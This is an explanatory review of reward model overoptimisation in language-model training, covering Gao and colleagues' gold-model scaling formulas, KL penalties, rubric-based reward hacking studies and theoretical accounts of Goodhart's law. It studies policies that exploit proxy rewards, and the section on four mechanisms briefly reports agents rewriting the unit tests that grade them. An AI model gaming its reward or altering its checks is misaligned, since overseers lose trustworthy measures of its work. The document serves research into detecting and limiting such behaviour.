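When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead of KL, reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning still needed a larger rise in proxy score at first to match best-of-n's gold score, but it later reached a higher gold peak. An advantage of using proxy score is that the optimiser raises it directly. However, each proxy has its own scale, so experiments with different proxies are hard to compare on this axis.

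The number of samples, n, is known exactly, without estimating probabilities, but it measures optimisation pressure only for selection methods. It can also rise without changing the selected answer. On the riddle in Gao's experiment, best-of-n returned the same answer at n = 100, 300 and 1,000.

The number of training steps is always available, and it works well for comparing runs with identical settings. It works poorly for comparing runs with different settings, because the effect of a step depends on the learning rate and the batch size. The effect of a step can also change within a run. In Gao's experiment, KL divergence without a KL penalty grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so the second hundred steps added about three times as much as the first.

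### The proxy–target gap and the peak

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures optimisation pressure in training steps. The team trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini marking each answer against a written list of criteria. Every 20 steps, both this judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 percentage points.

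Yang and colleagues do not interpret the size of that gap. The stronger judge may be stricter, which would produce a gap even without optimisation. But a constant difference in strictness cannot make one curve fall while the other rises. Measuring both scores as gains over the reference policy removes a constant offset, but not a difference in units, which Gao and colleagues corrected by rescaling. This comparison also does not rule out that the stronger judge's own errors change as the policy changes, so Yang and colleagues also examined which criteria the training judge wrongly marked as met.

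The gap can widen even when the policy is not getting worse, because purely random errors can also widen it. Wahi shows that if the proxy's errors all lie within a range of width $M$, a policy with KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ from the reference policy can change the gap by at most $M\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. This limit is a tenth of $M$ at 0.02 nats and reaches $M$ at 2 nats. Errors in that range can never change the gap by more than $M$ anyway, so the limit rules nothing out in experiments that run to 6 or 10 nats.

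The peak target score and the pressure at which it occurs are more useful for deciding when to stop. Overoptimisation begins at that pressure, which Khalaf and colleagues call the hacking threshold. They proved that under certain conditions, which best-of-n satisfies when proxy scores are continuous, the expected target score has at most one turning point. As pressure increases, it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Someone with access to target scores can therefore search for the peak without having to check for a second one at higher pressure.

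The peak does not show how steep the decline is afterwards. On science questions, Yang and colleagues compared the standard method with a version that randomly ignores about half the criteria at each step. The peaks were close, at 67.5% and 69.8%, but the averages over steps 400 to 600 were 50.4% and 57.4%. A measured peak is also likely to be slightly too high, because it is the best of about 30 noisy measurements and so is subject to the optimizer's curse too.

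Averages can hide errors among the highest-scoring answers, which have the most influence on further optimisation. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) therefore compares the full distributions of proxy and gold scores every 300 training steps, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. This detects differences in the tails even when the averages are equal. But it does not compare scores answer by answer, so two models could produce the same distribution while giving high scores to different answers.

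### Regret

Aminian and colleagues define regret as the expected target score of an optimal policy minus that of the policy used. The result depends on which optimal policy is chosen for comparison. In Wahi's example, best-of-9 with proxy A has a target score of 0.68. A policy that always chose output c would score 0.90, so the regret against it is 0.22. Best-of-9 guided by the target itself would score 0.82, so the regret against that policy is 0.14.

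The unrestricted comparison combines the effects of too little optimisation and optimisation in the wrong direction. It gives the reference policy a regret of 0.59, even though that policy has not been optimised against the proxy. Comparing policies at equal n isolates the loss caused by using the proxy. Both comparisons require enough access to the target to know what the better policy would have achieved, so they are limited to small examples, complete tables of measurements and experiments with a stand-in for the target.

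### Rolling correlation and the legal-reasoning study

Another approach is to track whether individual outputs with high proxy scores still have high target scores. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) calculated the correlation between the two scores over a moving window of 128 scores while training Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions. Their proxy was a hand-written formula rather than a learned model, and it rewarded citations, legal jargon and length regardless of whether the answer was right. The known correct answers gave an exact measure of the target, which they recorded but did not use in training.

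The proxy score rose from about −0.5 to 1.7. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, almost entirely because the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. Of the roughly 35 properly formatted answers, 65.7% were correct, but that sample is too small to show whether the model's legal reasoning had deteriorated.

The cause may simply have been a length limit. Responses could not exceed 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the instructions asked for the answer at the end. The proxy rewarded responses longer than this limit, so they grew until they were cut off. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they cannot yet distinguish this from a learned tendency to avoid answering. They also ran the experiment with only one random seed.

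The correlation ended at −0.020, which is indistinguishable from zero, since chance alone typically produces values of around 0.09 in either direction for 128 unrelated pairs of scores. It had stayed near zero throughout training, so it did not show when the model began to fail. More generally, correlation does not change if every answer in a window becomes worse by the same amount, and it can drop simply because the policy's outputs have become too similar to rank.

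Sahoo and Shenk also report a "Regret Gap", which is closer to a proxy–target gap than to regret. With $\bar p_t$ and $\bar s_t$ as the smoothed proxy and target scores at time $t$, it is:

$$G_t = (\bar p_t - \bar p_0) - \alpha(\bar s_t - \bar s_0)$$

The constant α converts target points into proxy points. Sahoo and Shenk estimated it from the first tenth of training, assuming that both scores moved together during that period. That assumption is doubtful here because, between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy score rose while accuracy on a smaller test set fell from 50.0% to 33.3%.

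The gap reached 1.097, but little of it reflects the collapse in accuracy. The target score gave 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Before training, the model got 50% of questions right and 40% wrong, for an average score of 0.10. After training, it got 7.2% right and 3.7% wrong, for an average of 0.035. A model that guesses scores almost the same on this scale as one that never answers. Nearly all of the reported gap therefore comes from the rise in the proxy score.

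The study's KL figures are hard to compare with others because Sahoo and Shenk do not state whether they are averages per token or totals per response. The figures rose from 0.00093 at step 15 to 0.00725 at step 45. If they are totals, the policy had barely moved by step 45. If they are per-token averages, the later figure comes to about 1 nat for a response of 136 tokens, the average length near the start of training.

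The contents of a rolling window also change as the policy changes. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends measuring the correlation on a fixed sample of tasks instead, with experts judging each new version's outputs by the same procedure. Engineers should choose the statistic before seeing the results and put an uncertainty interval around any change. A fall in the correlation could still have several causes, including a loophole in the proxy, a shift in the experts' standards or missing records. A fixed sample also gradually stops resembling the system's current work, so the correlation can hold steady on old tasks after it has fallen on new ones.

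## The 2022 gold-model experiments: how the target score rises and falls

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, gold scores rose, flattened and then fell as optimisation pressure increased, while proxy scores kept rising. This happened with both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Two short formulas fit the gold curves well enough to predict how much optimisation a policy can undergo before its gold score starts to fall.

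### Two formulas for the gold score

Both formulas use $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. When a policy changes only slightly, its KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so the square root behaves like an ordinary distance. In an online discussion of the results, Gao and colleagues said they used KL mostly because earlier work had measured optimisation that way. The gold score is the gain over the reference policy, so it is 0 at $d = 0$:

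$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β come from fitting the formula to measured gold scores, separately for each method. This β is unrelated to the β in the KL penalty. In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial slope, and β sets how quickly the slope declines. In the reinforcement-learning formula, α is the gold score at 1 nat, because log 1 is 0.

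### Where the curves peak

A curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak is at

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

(A figure caption in the 2022 paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but this is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25, where $d$ = 2.5 (6.25 nats). Setting $\log n - (n-1)/n$ equal to 6.25 gives about 1,400 samples. The overstatement Beirami and colleagues found in this expression doesn't affect the conversion, because Gao and colleagues used the same expression to place their best-of-n results on the horizontal axis.

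| n | KL by the formula (nats) | Predicted gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.18 |
| about 1,400 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |

The top of the curve is nearly flat. Best-of-16 already achieves four-fifths of the maximum gain, and going from 100 samples to 1,400 adds only 0.07 to the target score. Under the formula, the gain disappears at twice the peak's distance, or four times its KL divergence. In this example that is 25 nats, which would take best-of-n about 200 billion samples per answer, too many to draw in practice.

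For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$. Setting it to zero gives $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$, and substituting this into the formula leaves only β inside the brackets:

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*.$$

The same constants would put this peak at almost 3,000 nats, so values of α and β from one method can't be used for the other. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, also invented, the peak is at $d$ = 4.5, or 20 nats, with a gold score of 1.79. The gold score then falls more gradually than for best-of-n. At twice the peak value of $d$, the gain is still 61% of its maximum, and the score returns to its starting value at 2.7 times the peak value of $d$.

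In *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a lecture on these experiments, Lambert estimates that reinforcement learning used about ten times as much KL divergence as best-of-n.

### How well the formulas hold

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new gold scores accurately. This supports the formula more strongly than a good fit to existing data would, because they chose it before seeing the new scores.

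Taking sixty times as many samples only increases $d$ from 2.4 to 3.2, so the extrapolation is smaller than it sounds. How demanding the test was depends on the proxy. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the formula predicts a fall of just 0.09 over that range, which would be hard to distinguish from a curve that levels off. With the same α and β = 0.4, it predicts a fall from 0.07 to −0.84, which would be easy to detect. The smoothness of the best-of-n curves is weaker evidence than it looks because the estimates for different values of n reuse answers from the same pool.

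For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to the early part of each curve and compared its predictions with the rest. They had chosen the formula by experimenting with complete curves, so these were not advance predictions.

The reinforcement-learning formula also fails near $d = 0$. Its $-\log d$ term grows without limit there, so the predicted curve starts out vertical. This conflicts with the upper bound Aouad and colleagues derived for normally distributed target scores, which is $1.41d$ when their standard deviation is 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the formula exceeds that bound at any KL divergence below about 0.13 nats.

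Gao and colleagues tried two alternatives with a finite slope at zero. Replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$ made extrapolation substantially worse. The other alternative, a power law $d(\alpha - \beta d^{\gamma})$, requires a third constant and becomes the best-of-n formula when γ = 1. The best fits for reinforcement learning had a small γ, where $d^{\gamma}$ is approximately $1 + \gamma\log d$, so the power law was almost the same as their existing formula.

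Both formulas must also fail at very large distances, where they predict gold scores that fall without limit. A policy that writes answers of limited length has a finite number of possible answers, so its average gold score cannot fall below that of the worst one.

Proxy scores were harder to model than gold scores. For best-of-n they were almost linear in $d$, but curved enough that a linear fit worked poorly. Gao and colleagues then fitted the gold-score formulas to the proxy scores and got much smaller values of β, but these fits predicted proxy scores that were too low at high KL. The proxy–target gap depends on both curves, so there is no reliable formula for it either. Ordinary training provides no gold scores, so α and β cannot be fitted there.

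*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of gold scores, and the formula fitted the policies' win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL.

The same rise and fall appears in newer experiments, including Yang and colleagues' experiments with written criteria, but the gold score does not always rise first. Khalaf and colleagues ran best-of-n on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers per prompt, using a reward model from the AlpacaFarm project as the gold model. With some proxies, the gold score fell from the start. The best-of-n formula can describe such a curve only if α is zero or negative, and the best n is then 1.

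### Larger proxies

To isolate the effect of proxy size, Gao and colleagues kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons. For best-of-n, both α and β changed smoothly and roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the proxy's size. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and Lambert describes their gold curves as turning over later and more gently.

For reinforcement learning, the same α fitted proxies of every size, and only β varied. The formula therefore implies that all the proxies give the same gold score at a KL divergence of 1 nat and differ only later. The peak is also very sensitive to β. In the example with α = 1, reducing β from 0.40 to 0.35 doubles the KL divergence at the peak, from 20 to 41 nats, and raises the peak score from 1.79 to 2.24. For best-of-n, the same proportional reduction in β would increase the KL divergence at the peak by only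 31%.

These trends can be used to estimate the peak for a proxy of an untested size, provided that gold scores are available for several other sizes. However, the trends may overstate the benefit of size. Gao and colleagues added in the version of the paper published in 2023 that the gold-model design gives only a lower bound on overoptimisation, and that the underestimate probably gets worse as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. Some of the improvement from 3 million to 3 billion parameters could therefore come from the proxy's growing similarity to the gold model, which wouldn't help if the target were human approval.

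In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models and a different kind of proxy. Their gold model was a 32-billion-parameter language model trained to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes. The proxies were smaller language models trained on the gold model's labels to name the better of two stories. During training, the policy wrote pairs of stories, the proxy chose one from each pair, and the update made that story more likely relative to the other.

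The Elo ratings are calculated from the gold model's choices between stories by different policies. With proxies that gave a verdict without explaining it, a 4-billion-parameter policy reached a peak rating of 1488 with a 4-billion-parameter proxy, 1549 with 8 billion and 1719 with 14 billion. Increasing the proxy's size therefore still helped when the proxy was larger than the policy. The benefit was less regular with proxies that wrote out their reasoning first, as the peak was 1507 with the 8-billion-parameter proxy and 1451 with the 14-billion-parameter one. The gold model and all the proxies belonged to the Qwen3 family, so these results do not remove the concern about similarity.

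### The threshold near 2,000 comparisons

Training the proxies on more data also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimisation, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and optimising against them barely improved the gold score.

One possible explanation was that small datasets gave the proxy too few training updates. Gao and colleagues tested this by training one proxy on 2,000 comparisons four times over and another on 8,000 different comparisons once, so both trained on 8,000 examples in total. Repeating comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. A proxy that gives every answer an even chance has a loss of 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. One pass through the 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss on held-out data to 0.686, and four passes reduced it to 0.684. One pass through the 8,000 comparisons reduced it to 0.655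 and led to much better gold scores.

Larger proxies generally improved faster above the threshold but needed nearly as much data as smaller ones to reach it. Gao and colleagues noted in 2022 that this contradicted other findings inside OpenAI, where they worked, and might be peculiar to their set-up, so 2,000 may not be a general minimum.

They also suspected that two proxies with the same loss on held-out data would withstand optimisation equally well, whether that loss came from a larger network or from more data. The gold scores at n = 1,000 supported this only weakly. α and β also varied less cleanly with the amount of data than with proxy size. The 2022 paper gives no formula for how they depend on data, and Aouad and colleagues set out to provide one in 2026.

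### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, both optimised against a 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. The two gold curves peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gaps between proxy and gold scores were nearly equal, although a more capable policy might be expected to find a proxy's faults sooner. A 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results.

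One possible explanation, according to Gao and colleagues, is that optimisation only reweights the answers a policy already produces. A larger reference policy would then imitate the human demonstrations better without putting more pressure on the proxy. They call their study of policy size brief and say that two sizes may not be enough to reveal a trend. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* nevertheless cites the result to help justify using a policy of only 410 million parameters.

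Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found something similar with policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. GPT-4o mini marked medical answers against written criteria during training, and three stronger models re-marked them afterwards. At intervals, the team measured the share of criteria newly credited by GPT-4o mini that all three stronger models rejected. This share began near 39% for every policy and rose by about 25 percentage points. The larger policies wrote better answers according to the stronger models, but a similar share of their apparent progress was false. The stronger models' scores peaked at step 250 for the smallest policy and step 200 for the middle one, but were highest for the largest at step 400, when its run ended.

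In the experiments by Raychev and colleagues, the effect of policy size depended on the proxy. Training lasted about 460 steps. With a 4-billion-parameter proxy that reasoned before its verdict, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. With a proxy of the same size that gave only a verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy kept improving until about step 450.

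A peak after fewer training steps does not necessarily contradict the 2022 result, which concerned KL divergence. A larger policy could move further from the reference policy at each step, and so peak in fewer steps but at the same KL divergence. In Gao's experiment the larger policy moved less per step, but that experiment used a different training algorithm. It remains uncertain whether the peak stays at the same KL divergence over a wide range of policy sizes.

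### The KL penalty as early stopping

To test whether the KL penalty prevents overoptimisation, Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size with several penalty strengths. A stronger penalty made the KL divergence level off sooner, but at any KL divergence, the gold score was the same whatever the penalty. Training with a penalty therefore had the same effect on the gold score as training without one and stopping earlier.

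If this is right, a penalty can prevent overoptimisation only when it is strong enough to hold the policy near the peak, and a penalty stronger than that gives up part of the possible gain. Setting the penalty therefore requires knowing where the peak is, as does choosing when to stop training.

The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, as theory predicts. The gold score did not rise with it, so the gap between the proxy and gold scores was larger with the penalty than without, and Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of their other runs.

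They warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to training settings, most of which they had left at their defaults. Their algorithm, PPO, also discourages large moves away from a recent version of the policy, which slows the growth of KL divergence even without an explicit penalty. They did not know why this implicit penalty seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit one.

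Later results suggest that the penalty is weak mainly because it measures distance from the reference policy without accounting for where the proxy is accurate. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compares several penalty strengths with a method that keeps the policy's answers similar to the proxy's training data. With the penalty, the gold score rose consistently only close to the reference policy. The other method avoided overoptimisation at larger KL divergences.

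Raychev and colleagues varied the strength of a similar constraint in their training method. The peak gold rating was 357 at the strongest setting and 1122 at the weakest. This fits the early-stopping account if the tightly constrained policies stopped short of their peaks. However, the surviving KL figures had been smoothed, so we can't tell from them whether the gold score was the same at equal KL divergence.

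Developers differ on whether to use a KL penalty. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most systems trained on human preferences still used one as of 2026. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) cite the 2022 result as evidence that the penalty may not improve performance. They note that some developers have dropped it for tasks where a program checks the answer, but warn that leaving it out is riskier with a learned reward model. In their summarisation experiments, they got better results by periodically replacing the reference policy with a more recent one, which keeps the penalty without tying the policy to its starting point.

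### A prediction for repeated retraining

Replacing the proxy is another way to continue past the peak. In iterated training, people label fresh outputs from the current policy, engineers train a new proxy on those labels, and optimisation resumes. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning formula to predict how much this would help.

Suppose training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds. Each round covers $d/k$ and, according to the formula, adds

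$$\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)$$

to the gold score. Adding up the $k$ rounds, and writing $\log(d/k)$ as $\log d - \log k$, gives

$$R_k(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

A single round covering the same distance would give a gold score of $d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$, so retraining over $k$ rounds adds $\beta d\log k$. With α = 1, β = 0.4 and a total distance of 4.5, the gold score is 1.79 with one round and about 4.3 with four.

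The derivation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. They might not, because the answers change as the policy improves, and a new proxy may be less accurate at distinguishing between good answers than between the original ones.

It also assumes that the distances add up, so that two rounds of length 1 take the policy a distance of 2 from where it began. The evidence was that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew steadily, as it would if the policy kept moving in one direction. If each round took it in an unrelated direction, the KL divergences would add up instead, and two rounds of length 1 would give a total distance of only about 1.4.

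Even if both assumptions hold, the prediction must fail beyond some number of rounds. If each round stops at its own peak, the formula predicts that $k$ rounds gain $k$ times as much as one, so the gold score could rise forever. If the total distance is fixed, adding rounds makes each one shorter, until they fall in the region near zero where the formula fails. In the example, each round would exceed the limit derived by Aouad and colleagues once there were more than 12 rounds. Gao and colleagues expected the prediction to break down but did not know after how many rounds. In the 2025 experiments on iterated training, the gains shrank after about three.

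## Why the target score falls while the proxy score rises

The formulas fitted to the 2022 experiments describe how the gold score rises and then falls, but they do not explain it. An explanation has to show why optimisation helps at first and later does harm. Random error in the proxy, the simplest candidate, can't produce the later fall.

### Selection on noise

Suppose a proxy score $\hat X$ is the target score $X$ plus an error $Z$, where $X$ and $Z$ are independent and normally distributed. Gao and colleagues proved that outputs with a proxy score of $\hat x$ then have an expected target score of

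$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\,\bigl(\hat x - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\bigr).$$

The fraction of a proxy gain that carries over to the target is the slope from regressing the target $X$ on the proxy $\hat X$, which is their covariance divided by the variance of $\hat X$. The covariance equals $\mathrm{Var}(X)$ because the error is independent of the target. If the error and the target have equal variance, a proxy gain of 4 points yields a target gain of 2, and the other 2 points are error. If the error has three times the target's variance, the same proxy gain yields a target gain of 1 point.

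More noise makes the line flatter, but the slope never becomes negative. The same line holds approximately for non-normal errors if they stay within a narrow range and the target is normal. Gold scores did fall in the 2022 experiments, so the errors there must have violated at least one of these assumptions.

Dropping independence alone is not enough. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, kept the normal distributions but let the error depend on the target. If the target has variance $a$, the error has variance $b$ and their covariance is $c$, the slope becomes

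$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}.$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the slope is 0.67 when $c = 0$ and 0.6 when $c = 0.5$. When $c = -0.6$, it is 1.33, so the target rises faster than the proxy because the errors lower the proxy scores of good outputs. The slope can be negative only if the error varies more than the target, and a negative slope means the proxy and target are negatively correlated from the start. The relationship is always a straight line, so the target cannot rise and then fall as the proxy increases.

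A low correlation between proxy and target among heavily selected outputs is not in itself evidence that the target score has started to fall. In the analysis above, with independent errors and equal variances of 1, the correlation is 0.71 over all outputs but only about 0.2 among outputs with a proxy score above 6. It approaches zero as the threshold rises, although the expected target score keeps increasing. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the "benign" form of Goodhart's law.

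### Four mechanisms

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the failures covered by Goodhart's law into four types, which later work on reward models adopted:

- **Regressional:** the proxy is an imperfect measure, so selecting for high scores also selects for error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone.
- **Extremal:** optimisation produces outputs outside the range in which the proxy tracked the target.
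- **Causal:** the proxy and target are correlated, but changing one does not change the other.
- **Adversarial:** an agent with its own aims games the proxy.

According to *Embedded Agency*, regressional failure looks like the easiest to deal with, because Bayes' rule gives the correction, which is to shrink each score towards the average. If the slope of the target score against the proxy score is 0.5, this halves each score's distance from the average. Shrinking corrects the forecast of the target score but keeps the outputs in the same order, so best-of-n still picks the same one. The choice can improve only if engineers know that some scores are noisier than others.

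Gao and colleagues suggested how these types might correspond to the two constants in their formulas. Proxy scores rise roughly in proportion to $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. They attributed the difference between that slope and α to regressional failure, and β, which bends the gold curve downwards, mostly to extremal failure. In their example of extremal failure, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length, and the policy then writes answers so long that adding more no longer improves them. The fall in β with proxy size would then mean that larger proxies are more reliable on unfamiliar outputs.

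This mapping is an interpretation, because no experiment separated the mechanisms. Any curve that bends downwards has a positive β, whatever the cause. The mapping also fits reinforcement learning less well than best-of-n. In the reinforcement-learning formula, α is the gold score at 1 nat, not an initial slope. Below 1 nat the logarithm is negative, so a larger β raises the predicted gold score, which errors on unfamiliar outputs should not do.

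Causal failure would be hard to distinguish from regressional failure in these curves, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. If informative answers tend to be long, best-of-n can pick long answers and still tend to get informative ones, because it chooses among answers the reference policy wrote. Reinforcement learning, however, can make answers longer without adding information. Causal failure should therefore make reinforcement learning gain less gold score than best-of-n for the same proxy score. This happened at first in the 2022 experiments, but reinforcement learning later reached the higher peak, so causal failure cannot be the main difference between the methods.

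The 2022 experiments probably contain no adversarial failures. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately and warned that their formulas might stop holding once models could. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) uses the term for any adversary who games a metric, including people outside the system. Researchers have since reported agents that rewrite the unit tests used to grade them, which is much closer to what Gao and colleagues meant.

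### Features the proxy leaves out

A proxy can also do harm when all its measurements are correct. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that people value and a limit on how much of them can exist together. The proxy depends on only some of these attributes, and increasing those uses up resources that sustained the others.

Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The target is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy because the other two are harder to measure. With invented starting values, and no attribute allowed below 0, optimisation goes like this:

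| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | Target score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Peak | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 6.4 | 3 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, a small increase in revenue and engagement lowers diversity and well-being by only a seventh as much. The loss per point gained grows as revenue and engagement rise, and past the target score's peak it exceeds one point. The proxy score still rises because it does not include diversity or well-being.

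Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if such a process settles down, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its minimum. Otherwise the optimiser could take a little more from that attribute and use it to raise the proxy. Whether this is disastrous depends on how people value trade-offs. If two attributes trade one for one and people care about them equally, then 1,000 of the first and −990 of the second is as good as 5 of each, and optimising the first alone does no damage. By their second theorem, full optimisation of any incomplete proxy pushes the target score below any chosen level if two conditions hold. Every state within the resource constraint that has an extremely high or low attribute must have a target score no higher than a fixed level, and the omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

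A reward model reads the whole answer, so it may give every attribute some weight, but a small weight may not help much. If the recommender's proxy gave diversity and well-being a tenth of the weight of the other two, full optimisation would end with a target score of 15.5, still below the starting 16. It is less clear whether language models face trade-offs this strict, because an answer can often become both clearer and more accurate, at least until it runs into a length limit. Gao and colleagues noted that the curves in this model look very similar to their own, but this is weak evidence for the mechanism because other mechanisms produce the same shape.

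### The geometry of constraints

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the fall without assuming that the proxy omits anything. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. A policy's expected reward is the sum of each frequency times its reward, which is linear in the frequencies. The achievable frequencies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that never act at random.

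An optimiser starting inside the polytope can move directly towards higher proxy scores. If the proxy's direction is less than 90° from the target's, the target score rises too. When the optimiser reaches a face of the polytope, it can keep raising the proxy score only by moving along that face, which may lower the target score.

A two-dimensional version shows how this works. Let the achievable points satisfy $x + y \le 3$ with $x, y \ge 0$. The proxy is $x$, the target is $0.5x + y$, and the optimiser starts at (0, 1). It moves right until it reaches the slanted edge at (2, 1), which raises the target score from 1 to 2. It then moves down the edge to (3, 0), and the target score falls to 1.5. A target of $x + 0.5y$ would have risen throughout, from 0.5 to 2.5 to 3. The first target lies 63° from the proxy and the second 27°, which illustrates why a fall is less likely when the angle is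 small.

How often the target score falls depends on the environment. Karwowski and colleagues generated gridworlds, random environments and decision trees, drew pairs of random reward functions, and made proxies by mixing the two in different proportions. The target score fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of experiments. They counted falls of any size, and none of the proxies was learned from data, so the figure does not estimate how often learned proxies fail.

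The geometry also gives a stopping rule. If the angle between proxy and target is at most θ, the optimiser should stop when the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ, with the proxy's direction scaled to length 1. On the slanted edge the gain is 0.71. The first optimiser's threshold is sin 63°, or 0.89, so it stops at the edge, before the target falls. The second optimiser's threshold is sin 27°, or 0.45, so it continues. In the experiments this rule prevented every fall in the target, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It also requires a reliable upper bound on the angle, which is difficult to get without access to the target.

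Even a small error in the proxy can lead the optimiser to a policy that scores badly on the target. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an environment with an ordinary state worth 0, an intermediate state worth −1 per step, and a goal worth a large amount, say 100. After reaching the goal, the agent spends a very long time in the ordinary state. If a proxy gives the intermediate state 5 points instead of −1, staying there yields an average proxy score of 5, more than reaching the goal and waiting, while the target score averages −1. The 6-point error is small next to the value of the goal, but the agent can benefit from it at every step.

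For a language model that writes one answer to one prompt, each corner is a policy that always gives the same answer. Optimisation moves the policy towards always giving the answer with the highest proxy score, and the target score falls if that answer is worse than the mixture of answers along the way. The geometry explains the path but not why a learned proxy would give its highest score to a bad answer.

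### Why a limit on KL divergence can fail

KL penalties are meant to prevent this divergence by keeping the policy near outputs on which the proxy is accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that whether the penalties can do this depends on how often the proxy makes extreme errors.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the share of values above a threshold shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the threshold rises. Suppose the share of the reference policy's outputs with a proxy score above $t$ is $1/t^3$. One output in a billion then scores above 1,000. A policy that produces such outputs once in a thousand answers, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, raises the average proxy score by about 1 point or more, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of 0.013 nats. If it produces outputs scoring above 1 million once in a million answers,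 the gain is at least as large and the divergence is 0.00003 nats. Raising the threshold further can make the divergence arbitrarily small for the same gain. If the share above $t$ were $e^{-t}$, a light tail, a gain of 1 point by this method would require a divergence of about 1 nat however high the threshold.

If the proxy score has a heavy tail, a policy can have an arbitrarily high proxy score with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy. If the target is light-tailed, a policy so close to the reference cannot have a much higher target score, so nearly all of the proxy's gain must be error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the target score ends near the reference policy's average, not below it. They found the same difference between heavy and light tails when they replaced the KL penalty with a rule that accepts any output above a proxy threshold.

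The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that training under an ordinary KL penalty would more likely increase both the proxy score and the KL divergence. They think the bad outcome is more likely if developers hold the KL divergence at a set value. The policy could then raise its proxy score by making its rare exploits more extreme and letting the quality of its other answers fall.

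They also proved that if the error and target are independent and light-tailed, and the target has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the target score without limit.

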